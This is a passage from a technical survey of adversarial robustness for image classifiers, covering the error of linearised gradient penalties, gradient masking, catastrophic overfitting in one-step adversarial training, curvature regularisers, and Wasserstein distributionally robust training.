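The integrand is at most $\lambda t\|\delta\|_2^2$ in absolute value, so the integral is at most $\lambda\|\delta\|_2^2/2$. If two functions differ by at most some amount everywhere in a ball, then so do their maxima, so the same bound holds for the linearisation error. For an $\ell_2$ ball, the bound is $\lambda\varepsilon^2/2$. In an $\ell_\infty$ ball, all $d$ input entries can change by $\varepsilon$ at once, so $\delta$ can have $\ell_2$ length $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$ and the bound becomes $\lambda d\varepsilon^2/2$.

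| Input | $d$ | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Longest perturbation, $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$ | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 colour image | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 1.5λ |
| 224×224 colour image | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 | 18.5λ |

The error is of order $\varepsilon^2$, but this only describes how it shrinks as the budget does. At 8/255, $\varepsilon^2$ is about 0.001, but it is multiplied by $1{,}536\lambda$, so the error is not necessarily negligible. The bound for the larger image is 12 times as large, even though its budget is half the size.

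The factor $d$ is needed in the worst case. If the loss curves upwards equally in every direction, the error at each corner of the $\ell_\infty$ ball is exactly $\lambda d\varepsilon^2/2$. But in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) estimated the eigenvalues of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input) for CIFAR-10 networks, and found that only a few were large. Suppose just one eigenvalue is nonzero, equal to $\lambda$, with unit eigenvector $u$. The second-order error is then $\lambda\langle u,\delta\rangle^2/2$, which averages only $\lambda\varepsilon^2/2$ over the corners of the ball.

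But an attacker does not choose signs at random. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the average cosine between the loss gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 for a normally trained network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. If $g$ and $u$ are parallel, the FGSM perturbation gives $\langle u,\delta\rangle^2=\varepsilon^2\|u\|_1^2$. This equals $d\varepsilon^2$ when all entries of $u$ are the same size, and is about $0.64\,d\varepsilon^2$ when they look like draws from a normal distribution. So most of the factor $d$ can remain in the direction the attacker uses.

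The bound also needs a value for $\lambda$. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses the constants of a network's layers to compute an upper limit on the corresponding constant for the network's derivative. When no layer can stretch distances, the limit is the sum of the layers' curvature constants. This calculation requires activations with continuous derivatives.

### ReLU networks have no finite λ

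The derivative of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 at its kink, so no finite $\lambda$ works for an input region that contains one. Consider a loss that depends on a single pixel:

$$F(\delta)=\max\big(0,\;50(\delta-0.02)\big),\qquad \varepsilon=0.03$$

The gradient and the conjugate penalty are both 0 at the clean input. The attacker raises the pixel by 0.03, passes the kink at 0.02 and increases the loss by $50\times0.01=0.5$. The penalty is exact for budgets below 0.02, and above that the error grows in proportion to the excess, so the error is not of order $\varepsilon^2$ here. The second derivative at the clean input is also 0, so a second-order term computed there would not help.

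Rounding off the kink makes $\lambda$ finite but not useful. If the slope changes smoothly from 0 to 50 over a few thousandths of a unit, as it does for $F(\delta)=0.05\log(1+e^{1000(\delta-0.02)})$, then $\lambda=12{,}500$ and the bound is 5.6, about 11 times the true error. A better bound for such losses uses the total change in the gradient:

$$|\text{linearisation error}|\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|\nabla L(x+\delta)-g\big\|_*$$

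This bound follows from the same integral, with the dual norm in place of Cauchy–Schwarz, and it allows kinks. In the example it gives $0.03\times50=1.5$. However, it requires gradients from the whole ball, while the penalty was meant to use only the gradient at the centre.

### Gradient masking

A network masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead an attack to them, as in the one-pixel example. FGSM leaves the pixel unchanged because the gradient is 0, and so does PGD if it starts from the clean input. If PGD starts from a random perturbation between −0.03 and 0.03, it has a one-in-six chance of starting beyond the kink, and from there it climbs to the maximum. With thousands of pixels, that chance can be far smaller.

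Training on the conjugate penalty can encourage masking, because the penalty measures the gradient only at the training inputs. The network may reduce the penalty by becoming robust, or by flattening the loss only in a small neighbourhood of each training point.

Masking can occur even without kinks, because a confident prediction leaves almost no gradient to penalise, as we saw earlier with the logistic loss. *SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) shows that a second-order penalty has the same weakness. If a logistic model assigns probability $p$ to the correct class, the second derivative of its loss is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so it shrinks along with the gradient as $p$ approaches 1. When Ma and colleagues trained deep networks with a second-order penalty evaluated at the clean inputs, the networks became almost 100% confident and the penalty then had little effect.

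### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step adversarial training evaluates the true loss, but only at the FGSM point $x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. If the loss rises from the clean input, peaks halfway and returns to its clean value at the FGSM point, training does not penalize the peak, even though an attacker can reach it with a smaller step.

This failure does occur in real networks, and it begins suddenly. Wong and colleagues had named it catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked it in a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer image network) trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss at the PGD point had never been more than 5% above the loss at the FGSM point.

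They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an input and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}\big[\cos\big(\nabla L(x),\,\nabla L(x+\eta)\big)\big]$$

where each entry of $\eta$ is uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. It is 1 for a linear loss. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, so the gradient at the clean input became almost useless as a guide to gradients nearby. Alignment starts out high in an untrained network (0.85 in their ResNet-18), which explains why one-step training works at first.

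A much smaller convolutional network, with one layer and four filters, showed the mechanism. When it was trained at 10/255, one filter turned into an edge detector that amplifies pixel noise. The filter's ReLU units were mostly off on clean images, but a little noise switched nearly half of them on. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. As in the one-pixel example, the attacker can switch on units that are just below their kinks, but here there are many such units.

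A popular remedy was to start FGSM from a random point. Wong and colleagues thought this helped by making the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that explanation by forcing PGD's perturbations onto the corners of the ball, which removes the variety, and robust accuracy barely changed (50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training). They argue that the random start helps by shortening the perturbation. With the recommended step size, the average $\ell_2$ length falls from $8\sqrt d/255$ to about $7\sqrt d/255$, which reduces a quadratic error by nearly a quarter. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start, while the full step of 8/255 reached 36.4%. (Training was stopped early for all three networks, before any collapse.) The random start only raised the largest budget at which training worked from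 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was again 0%.

Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a multiple of

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla L(x),\,\nabla L(x+\eta)\big)$$

to the FGSM training loss. It prevented the collapse at every budget they tried on CIFAR-10, up to 32/255, at about three times the cost of FGSM training. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises the error of the linear approximation at the FGSM point instead, and combines this with a rescaled step.

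High alignment lets FGSM find the worst perturbation, but the conjugate penalty can still have the wrong value. In a linear model with logistic loss, all the gradients point the same way, so the alignment is 1 and FGSM is optimal. The penalty is still too small because the gradient gets longer as the attack proceeds, which the cosine does not measure.

### How linear are trained networks?

The measurements of local linearity described here date from 2018 to 2020, mostly on CIFAR-10, so they are better evidence about the mechanism than about the size of the error in a current network. The most direct one comes from Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*. They define

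$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\langle g,\delta\rangle\big|$$

which is the largest error of the linear approximation anywhere in the ball. The true worst-case loss therefore lies within $\gamma$ of the clean loss plus the conjugate penalty.

They estimated $\gamma$ with a 50-step search on networks trained at 8/255. After adversarial training with one or two PGD steps, $\gamma$ was around 10, which is more than four times the loss of a classifier that guesses uniformly among the ten classes. With four or more steps, it was around 0.1. Under a strong attack, the same networks had 0% accuracy if trained with one or two steps, and between 45.9% and 46.1% if trained with 4, 8 or 16. The search gives only lower bounds on $\gamma$, but a poor search is unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap.

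Adversarial training with a strong enough attack thus seems to produce the local linearity that the conjugate penalty assumes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw the same effect when they attacked a network at a budget of 4/255. Before fine-tuning on adversarial examples, the network classified 38.0% of images correctly under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After fine-tuning, it classified 61.0% and 56.9% correctly, so a single step found nearly all the errors that twenty steps did. A network trained on the penalty alone has no strong attack to keep it linear, so these results don't show that the penalty works as a training method.

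Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the first-order theory by measuring how well gradient norms predict vulnerability. They trained many networks with the same six-layer convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10, using gradient penalties, one-step attacks, 7-step PGD and another regulariser, each at a range of strengths. They plotted the share of images whose classification PGD could change against each network's average gradient norm. The networks fell close to a single curve, whatever the training method. Training with gradient penalties and training on attacks also gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability.

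This is good evidence at the budget they used, 0.5% of the pixel range. The usual budget of 8/255 is 3.1%, about six times as large, which makes the quadratic error bound about 39 times as large (1.5λ instead of 0.04λ). A theory that neglects curvature should do well in their test but could still fail at 8/255. They also found that, as training went on, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, so a small penalty on the training set does not guarantee a small one on new inputs.

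As images get larger, the error bound can grow faster than the penalty. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that at initialisation the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient grows as $\sqrt d$ for most standard architectures, and they saw the same growth after training on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to as much as 256 pixels a side. With $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$ fixed, the error bound grows as $d$, so the linear approximation could get relatively worse on larger images, though $\lambda$ may also change in practice. The dimension alone doesn't predict when linearisation fails. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with plain FGSM at 2/255 and 4/255 on ImageNet, whose images are much larger, and saw no catastrophic overfitting.

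### Penalising the error itself

If the linear approximation is only good for networks that are nearly linear, one option is to train for linearity. Qin and colleagues proposed the local linearity regulariser (LLR), which replaces the training loss with

$$L(x)+a\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+b\,\big|\langle g,\hat\delta\rangle\big|$$

where $\hat\delta$ is the perturbation at which the linear approximation is worst, and $a$ and $b$ are adjustable weights. The last term is at most $\|g\|_1\varepsilon$, the conjugate penalty. Finding $\hat\delta$ brings back an inner maximisation, but a short search is enough. On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR with 2 search steps reached 47.0% robust accuracy, against 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. (They tested on only 1,000 images.) On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, LLR reached 52.8% under their strongest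 attack and adversarial training 49.8%. At 16/255 on ImageNet the advantage disappeared, with both at about 6%.

Surprisingly, the gradient term is optional. With $b=0$ and two search steps, LLR still reached 44.5% on CIFAR-10, where two-step adversarial training had ended at 0%. Qin and colleagues explain this with an inequality for cross-entropy. If the correct class has probability $p$, then, up to the error of a quadratic model of the loss,

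$$|\langle g,\delta\rangle|\le\sqrt{2\gamma/p}$$

Cross-entropy is curved wherever a change in the network's outputs changes the predicted probabilities, so the loss can be nearly linear throughout the ball only if the outputs barely change. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $p=0.9$, the linear term is at most 0.47.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalise curvature directly. They start from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian $H$, which equals the average of $\|Hv\|_2^2$ over random Gaussian directions $v$. Two gradients a short distance $\tau$ apart give an estimate of $Hv$. Their method, CURE, saves computation by using only the FGSM direction, which tends to have high curvature, and adds a multiple of

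$$\big\|\nabla L(x+\tau v)-\nabla L(x)\big\|_2^2,\qquad v=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)}{\|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|_2}$$

The finite step is essential for ReLU networks because their outputs have zero second derivatives almost everywhere. In the one-pixel example, the gradient does not change after a step of 0.01 towards the kink, but changes by 50 after a step of 0.03.

They justify the penalty with a bound on the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that changes the classification. Let $c$ be the rise in loss needed for a mistake and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of $H$. If the loss is quadratic near $x$, the attacker has to move at least

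$$\frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}}-1\right)$$

with equality when $g$ points in the direction of greatest curvature. For $c=\|g\|_2=1$, a linear loss requires a perturbation of length 1, and $\nu=4$ halves this to 0.5. The gradient norm is the same in both cases, so a gradient penalty can't tell them apart.

On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of size 8/255, fine-tuning with CURE for 20 epochs gave 36.3% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 and 41.4% for a larger network. Adversarial training gave 43.7% and 45.8%, respectively. A gradient-free attack on the larger network did no better than PGD, which is evidence against gradient masking. Qin and colleagues' strongest attack later reduced the robust accuracy of a published CURE network to 37.6%.

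SOAR, the method of Ma and colleagues, keeps the gradient and the curvature together in one penalty. They write $\delta'$ for the perturbation with a 1 appended, so that the second-order approximation becomes a single quadratic form:

$$\langle g,\delta\rangle+\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta=\tfrac12\,\delta'^\top M\delta'-\tfrac12,\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}H&g\\ g^\top&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Maximising this over an $\ell_\infty$ ball is NP-hard in general, so they enlarge the ball to the $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$ that contains it. The enlarged ball is very generous. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 it lets the attacker change a single pixel value by 1.74, when the distance from black to white is 1. The resulting penalty is

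$$\frac{d\varepsilon^2+1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_z\|Mz\|_2-\frac12$$

with $z$ a vector of independent standard normal entries. Ma and colleagues state that this is an upper bound on the quadratic maximum, but it can fall below it. With one pixel, $\varepsilon=1$ and both derivatives equal to 1, the maximum is 1.5 and the formula gives 1.10. Using the root mean square of $\|Mz\|_2$ instead of its mean would restore the bound.

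To avoid the problem of confident predictions, SOAR first moves the input with a one-step attack of half the budget and computes the penalty there. The table gives results for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first-order penalty is $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, also computed after a one-step attack. APGD-DLR attacks the network by maximising a difference between its raw class scores instead of the cross-entropy.

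| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD | Under targeted APGD-DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 80.6% | 42.9% | 39.0% |
| First-order penalty | 65.8% | 32.3% | 27.6% |
| SOAR | 88.0% | 56.1% | 18.3% |

SOAR looks much better than adversarial training under PGD, but under the other attack it is worse than the first-order penalty it was meant to improve on. Changing only the attack lowers its accuracy by 38 points. Gradient masking would produce such a drop, because a confident network flattens the cross-entropy but not the raw scores. Ma and colleagues list masking as one possible cause. They also point out that SOAR kept 35.9% accuracy under a gradient-free attack, which would defeat a defence that relied on masking alone. This is reasonable evidence that SOAR does not fail completely, but its robust accuracy still can't be higher than 18.3%.

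### Why one gradient can miss the worst direction

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann argue in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that gradient penalties cannot in general stop iterative attacks, even when the network is linear throughout the ball. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the raw class scores with respect to the input, so that a perturbation $\delta$ changes the scores by $J\delta$. For cross-entropy, the loss gradient is $g=J^\top u$, where $u$ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the vector with a 1 for the correct class. A gradient penalty therefore controls $J$ only along the single direction $u$ given by the clean prediction.

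This is why the conjugate penalty was 0 in the earlier example with one pixel and three equally likely classes, where $J=(0,1,-1)^\top$ and $u=(-\tfrac23,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)^\top$ have inner product 0. Once an iterative attack changes the pixel, the two wrong classes have different probabilities, so $u$ changes and the inner product is no longer 0.

Alternately multiplying by $J$ and $J^\top$ is the power method, a standard way to find the input direction that moves the scores furthest. Roth and colleagues show that PGD does something very similar, whereas FGSM and gradient penalties correspond to a single round. They propose penalising the operator norm instead:

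$$\|J\|_{p,q}=\max_{\|v\|_p=1}\|Jv\|_q$$

In the example with $p=q=2$ this is $\sqrt2$, so the penalty reflects the danger. Training on it is provably equivalent to PGD training under three conditions: the ball lies inside one linear region of the network, the attack maximises the $\ell_q$ distance between the clean and perturbed scores, and the attack's step size goes to infinity. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 10-step attacks, networks trained on the $\ell_2$ version were as robust as adversarially trained ones. Unlike normally trained networks, both kinds of network stayed close to linear out to the training budget, well beyond a single linear region.

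The argument is weaker with two classes, because $u$ then always points along the difference between the two scores, so the gradient already gives the right direction for a linear network. The operator norm can be too strict, since it also penalises perturbations that raise every score equally and so leave the prediction unchanged. The gradient is also more accurate for small budgets, because the probabilities, and therefore $u$, barely change during the attack. This may be why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient penalties remained effective against PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range.

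Using the operator norm also loses the computational saving. Several rounds of the power method at each training step take as much computation as PGD adversarial training, and computing the norm exactly is NP-hard for an $\ell_\infty$ attack with score changes measured in $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$.

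## What changes when the attacker may shift the whole data distribution?

In ordinary adversarial training, each image has its own perturbation budget. Suppose the attacker instead has one budget for the whole dataset. The attacker can use more of it on some images than on others, and can even split an image by moving only part of its probability. The attacker is then replacing the data distribution with a nearby one. Linearising the loss still produces a penalty on the dual norm of the loss gradient, but how the penalty combines the gradients of different images depends on how distance counts toward the budget.

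### The Wasserstein distance

A transport plan turns one distribution into another by moving a certain amount of probability from each point to each other point. The Wasserstein distance of order $p\ge1$ is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\min_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma}\|x-x'\|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over the transport plans from $P$ to $Q$. At order $\infty$, the distance is the furthest that any probability has to move under the best plan. The order is a separate choice from the norm $\|\cdot\|$, which can be $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ or any other. For classification, the usual convention makes it infinitely expensive to change a label, so the attacker only moves inputs.

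Distributionally robust training minimises the worst average loss within a radius $r$ of the training data $P$:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{W_p(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L]$$

At order $\infty$, the attacker cannot move any probability mass further than $r$, so the problem is ordinary adversarial training with $\varepsilon=r$. A finite order $p$ limits only the average $p$-th power of the distance, so the attacker can move a little mass a long way. Every shift allowed at one order is also allowed at any lower order, which makes the order-1 attacker the strongest.

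The original motive was statistical. The training set is only a sample, but if the ball of radius $r$ around it contains the true distribution, the worst-case loss over the ball bounds the expected loss on new data. In high dimensions this needs a very large ball. Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe earlier guarantees in which the radius shrinks only as $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ samples in $d>2$ dimensions. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 entries each, this factor is 0.996, and halving it would take about $2^{3072}$ times as many images. Wu, Li and Mao prove that a radius of order $N^{-1/2}$ is enough for linear models. For a deep network at realistic sample sizes, it is safer to treat $r$ as the attacker's budget than as a margin for sampling error.

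### Strong duality

The worst distribution is hard to search for directly, but the problem has a dual with a single variable, a price $\lambda$ for moving probability. (In the last section $\lambda$ was the Lipschitz constant of the loss gradient, which is called $C$ here.) Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, state the theorem for finite orders as

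$$\sup_{W_p(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_\delta\big[L(x_i+\delta)-\lambda\|\delta\|^p\big]\Big\}$$

The supremum on the right is an attack on one image, with a penalty of $\lambda\|\delta\|^p$ on the perturbation instead of a hard limit. The same $\lambda$ applies to every image, and the term $\lambda r^p$ is $\lambda$ times the whole budget, $r^p$.

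For any multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, the dual objective is an upper bound on the worst-case average loss. Under any transport plan within the budget, the average loss after the move equals the average of $L(x+\delta)-\lambda\|\delta\|^p$ plus $\lambda$ times the average of $\|\delta\|^p$. The first part is at most the average of the suprema, and the second is at most $\lambda r^p$. Equality holds for some $\lambda$ because the attacker's gain and the budget are both linear in the transport plan, so the problem is an infinite-dimensional linear programme. The loss doesn't have to be convex or concave, but it can't grow faster than the $p$-th power of the distance. The squared loss of a linear model breaks this condition at order 1. Moving a fraction $r/t$ of an image's probability mass by a distance $t$ then raises the average loss roughly in proportion to $t$, which can grow without limit,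 so the worst case is infinite.

The one-pixel loss from the previous section, $\max(0,50(\delta-0.02))$, shows how much the order matters. Suppose the dataset is a single black pixel, pixel values range from 0 to 1, and $r=0.01$.

- At order $\infty$ the attacker can't reach the kink at 0.02, so the loss stays at 0.
- At order 2 the best attack moves one sixteenth of the probability by 0.04. The loss there is 1, so the average loss is 0.0625.
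- At order 1 the best attack moves 1% of the probability all the way to white, where the loss is 49, so the average loss is 0.49.

In the dual at order 1, 49 is the smallest multiplier for which no move raises the loss by more than the move is penalized, and $49\times0.01=0.49$. The loss gradient at the clean image is 0, so penalizing that gradient would miss the attack at both finite orders.

### Three averages of the gradient norm

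If we replace $L(x_i+\delta)$ with its linear approximation $L(x_i)+\langle g_i,\delta\rangle$, where $g_i$ is the loss gradient at image $i$, each supremum becomes the clean loss plus the conjugate of $\lambda\|\delta\|^p$ at $g_i$. We then only have to minimize over $\lambda$.

At order 1 the cost is a multiple of a norm, so its conjugate is 0 if $\|g_i\|_*\le\lambda$ and infinite otherwise. The price must be at least the largest gradient norm in the dataset, and the cheapest such price gives the penalty

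$$r\max_i\|g_i\|_*$$

At order 2 the conjugate is $\|g_i\|_*^2/(4\lambda)$. Let $G$ be the root mean square of the gradient norms. The expression to minimise is $\lambda r^2+G^2/(4\lambda)$, which is smallest at $\lambda=G/(2r)$ and equals $rG$ there. The same steps for any order above 1 give

$$r\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\|g_i\|_*^q\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

At order $\infty$, $q=1$ and the penalty is the plain average, as in the earlier sections.

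The proof in Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey, also shows how to divide the budget. For orders above 1, the attacker moves image $i$ a distance proportional to $\|g_i\|_*^{q-1}$, in the direction that the conjugate prescribes. For two images with gradient norms 1 and 3, the results are:

| Order | Penalty | Value | Distances moved |
|---|---|---|---|
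| 1 | $r$ × largest norm | $3r$ | 0 and $2r$ |
| 2 | $r$ × root mean square | $2.24r$ | $0.45r$ and $1.34r$ |
| $\infty$ | $r$ × average | $2r$ | $r$ and $r$ |

The distance the attacker moves each image also determines how strongly training reduces that image's gradient norm. If the gradient norm of image $i$ falls slightly, the penalty falls by that amount times the distance image $i$ moves, divided by $n$. So the order-1 penalty depends only on the image with the largest gradient norm, while the order-2 penalty gives more weight to images with larger gradient norms.

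Up to a constant factor, the order-2 penalty is the square root of the double backpropagation penalty. When the multiplier $\lambda$ is fixed, the attacker's gain is $G^2/(4\lambda)$, an average of squared norms. When the radius $r$ is fixed, the gain is $rG$. The two objectives have the same stationary points when $\lambda=G/(2r)$ and $G>0$. An average of squared norms splits into one term per image, but a root mean square or a maximum does not. The mini-batch value of either of these last two is, on average, no larger than the full-dataset value.

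### The error above order 1

The error bound from the last section carries over. If the loss gradient is $C$-Lipschitz, with its changes measured in the dual norm, the error at one image is at most $C\|\delta\|^2/2$. At any order from 2 upwards, the average of $\|\delta\|^2$ is at most $r^2$, so the total error is at most

$$\frac{Cr^2}{2}$$

Kuhn and colleagues give a result for whole-number orders that includes the upper half of this bound as a special case. Its order-3 version adds a term that depends on the norms of the Hessians at the data points and leaves a remainder of order $r^3$. This gives a distributional interpretation of curvature penalties such as CURE's.

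The expansion by Gao and colleagues allows $C$ to vary between inputs, provided that a suitable average of it is finite. The error then shrinks faster than $r$ as the dataset grows and the radius shrinks to zero. When the order $p$ is between 1 and 2, a small amount of probability can move far enough for the quadratic error to become a problem. Kuhn and colleagues deal with this by also assuming that, over long distances, the loss rises no faster than the $p$-th power of the distance. The remainder in their proof is then of order $r^p$, which gets close to the order of the penalty itself as $p$ approaches 1.

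These expansions don't cover ReLU networks, which have no finite $C$. For smooth networks, they justify a gradient penalty only when $r$ is much smaller than $G/C$, because at $r=G/C$ the error bound is half the penalty.

Kuhn and colleagues cite Bai, He, Jiang and Obloj (2024), Lyu and colleagues, and Finlay and Oberman as examples of the successful use of derivative and Lipschitz penalties in adversarial training. They point out that these penalties can make a convex training problem non-convex, whereas the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball stays convex in the weights if the original loss was. They therefore suggest the worst-case loss as a convex substitute for the penalties. This advantage doesn't apply to deep networks, because their training problems are already non-convex.

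### Order 1 and the Lipschitz constant

At order 1 the gradients at the data points can be almost irrelevant, because the attacker can carry a little probability a long way from them. What matters is the Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{lip}(L)$, the largest rise in loss per unit of distance between any two inputs. Moving probability an average distance of at most $r$ can't raise the average loss by more than $r\,\mathrm{lip}(L)$, so

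$$\sup_{W_1(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\le\mathbb{E}_P[L]+r\,\mathrm{lip}(L)$$

This is an equality if the loss is convex and inputs can lie anywhere in $\mathbb{R}^d$. The slope of a convex function never decreases along a ray, and for any tolerance, every starting point has a direction in which the slope eventually comes within that tolerance of $\mathrm{lip}(L)$. The attacker moves a fraction $r/t$ of the probability by a distance $t$ in such a direction and lets $t$ grow. Usually no single distribution attains the supremum. In the one-pixel example, the penalty of $50r=0.5$ would be exact if pixel brightness were unbounded, but the true answer was 0.49 because pixels were limited to the range from 0 to 1.

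For order 1, Gao and colleagues also argue that the largest gradient norm in the dataset converges to the Lipschitz constant as the dataset grows, provided the loss is Lipschitz and the true distribution has a continuous density. This also requires the density to be positive near points where the loss is close to its steepest, a condition they do not state. For example, if every image stayed well to the left of the kink in the one-pixel loss, all the gradients would be 0 regardless of how many images there were.

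For linear models they drop the convexity requirement. If the loss is $\ell(\langle w,x\rangle)$, or $\ell(y\langle w,x\rangle)$ for labels $y=\pm1$, it is enough that $\ell$ reaches its steepest slope $L_\ell$ far out:

$$\sup_{W_1(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+r\,L_\ell\,\|w\|_*$$

The paper states the condition as $\ell'(t)\to L_\ell$ when $|t|\to\infty$. Its own examples, the absolute, hinge and logistic losses, don't satisfy this at both ends, but the proof only needs the steepest slope at one end. For the hinge loss, the result is again the support vector machine penalty, but it now holds even when the data are separable, because the attacker can split a data point's probability mass and move a small part of it far past the kink of the hinge.

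This attacker is very strong. In the earlier example of a point with logistic loss, a margin of 5 and $r\|w\|_*=5$, the worst-case loss rises from 0.69 under ordinary adversarial training to 5.01 at order 1. The penalty $r\|w\|_*$ is the same whatever the data, so classifying a point with a large margin does not reduce it.

### Losses that are not convex

For a non-convex loss the Lipschitz penalty can be too large. Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, bound the excess. Let $\bar L$ be the convex envelope of $L$, which is the largest closed convex function that never exceeds it. The worst case for $L$ is at least the worst case for $\bar L$, and the formula for convex losses applies to $\bar L$. Therefore

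$$\text{excess}\;\le\;r\big(\mathrm{lip}(L)-\mathrm{lip}(\bar L)\big)+\mathbb{E}_P[L-\bar L]$$

The excess is also never more than $r\,\mathrm{lip}(L)$, since the attacker can leave the data unchanged. The proof solves the inner supremum with Toland's duality for differences of convex functions. The result holds for general input spaces and a broad class of transport costs.

The bound is zero for convex losses, but it can be uninformative for a neural network. For example, the loss $|f(x)-y|$ lies between 0 and 1. A convex function bounded above on the whole space is constant, so $\bar L$ is constant, its Lipschitz constant is 0, and the first term is the entire penalty.

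Cranko and colleagues also extend the chain of inequalities to ordinary adversarial training. An attacker who moves every image by at most $r$ stays within the order-1 ball, so the adversarial loss at budget $r$ is at most the order-1 worst case, which is at most the clean loss plus $r\,\mathrm{lip}(L)$. They show that the order-1 attacker gains nothing from splitting if the data distribution has no point masses and sits on a compact set where the loss is continuous. They wrongly add that finite datasets meet this condition, but a finite dataset consists entirely of point masses. In the single-pixel example with $r=0.01$, the attacker achieves nothing by moving the whole image but achieves 0.49 by splitting it.

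To see how loose the chain is in practice, they generated 100 random classifiers from Gaussian kernels centred on MNIST digits, and compared the adversarial loss that PGD found with the Lipschitz-regularised loss. The two losses were close for every classifier. PGD can only underestimate the adversarial loss, so the true gap is no larger than the measured one. But these classifiers were smooth functions with random coefficients, and a trained network may be much steeper in some places away from its data than near it.

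Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, weaken the conditions for exactness. They measure slopes only from the data points. Their constant $K$ has to satisfy

$$|L(x')-L(x_i)|\le K\,\|x'-x_i\|$$

for every training image $x_i$ and every permitted input $x'$, but not for two arbitrary inputs. The order-1 worst case is then at most $\mathbb{E}_P[L]+rK$. It equals this if, from each $x_i$, some input at least $r$ away has a loss that is higher by almost $K$ times the distance. The minimum distance is there because the attacker moves a fraction $r/t$ of the image by a distance $t$, and a fraction can't exceed 1.

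In the one-pixel example, the steepest slope from the black pixel is 49, reached at white, and the theorem gives exactly 0.49. So the loss doesn't need to stay steep out to infinity, and the input space can be bounded. The condition is still demanding for a dataset of many images, because the same $K$ must be nearly attained from every image.

Chu and colleagues have a similar theorem for higher orders, which covers the squared loss of a linear model at order 2. If the residuals are $r_i$, the targets are fixed and $\rho=r\|w\|_*$, the worst case is

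$$\bigg(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\sum_i r_i^2}+\rho\bigg)^2$$

For residuals of 1 and 3 and $\rho=0.3$, this gives 6.43, while ordinary adversarial training gives 6.29. Each exceeds the clean loss plus its matching gradient penalty by $\rho^2=0.09$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ norm, the square root of the expression is again a form of the square-root Lasso. Wu and colleagues identify the losses that have an exact formula of the classical kind at each order and claim there are no others, but they analyze only linear models.

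A Lipschitz penalty can also be hard to compute. Kuhn and colleagues note that finding the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard in the $\ell_\infty$ norm even for some convex losses, and Cranko and colleagues cite the same result for neural networks. At order 1, duality therefore replaces a search around each image with a search over the whole input space.

### Fixing the price instead of the radius

One can also choose $\lambda$ in advance and leave the radius open. At order 2 with the $\ell_2$ norm, each image then contributes

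$$\varphi_\lambda(x)=\sup_\delta\big\{L(x+\delta)-\lambda\|\delta\|_2^2\big\}$$

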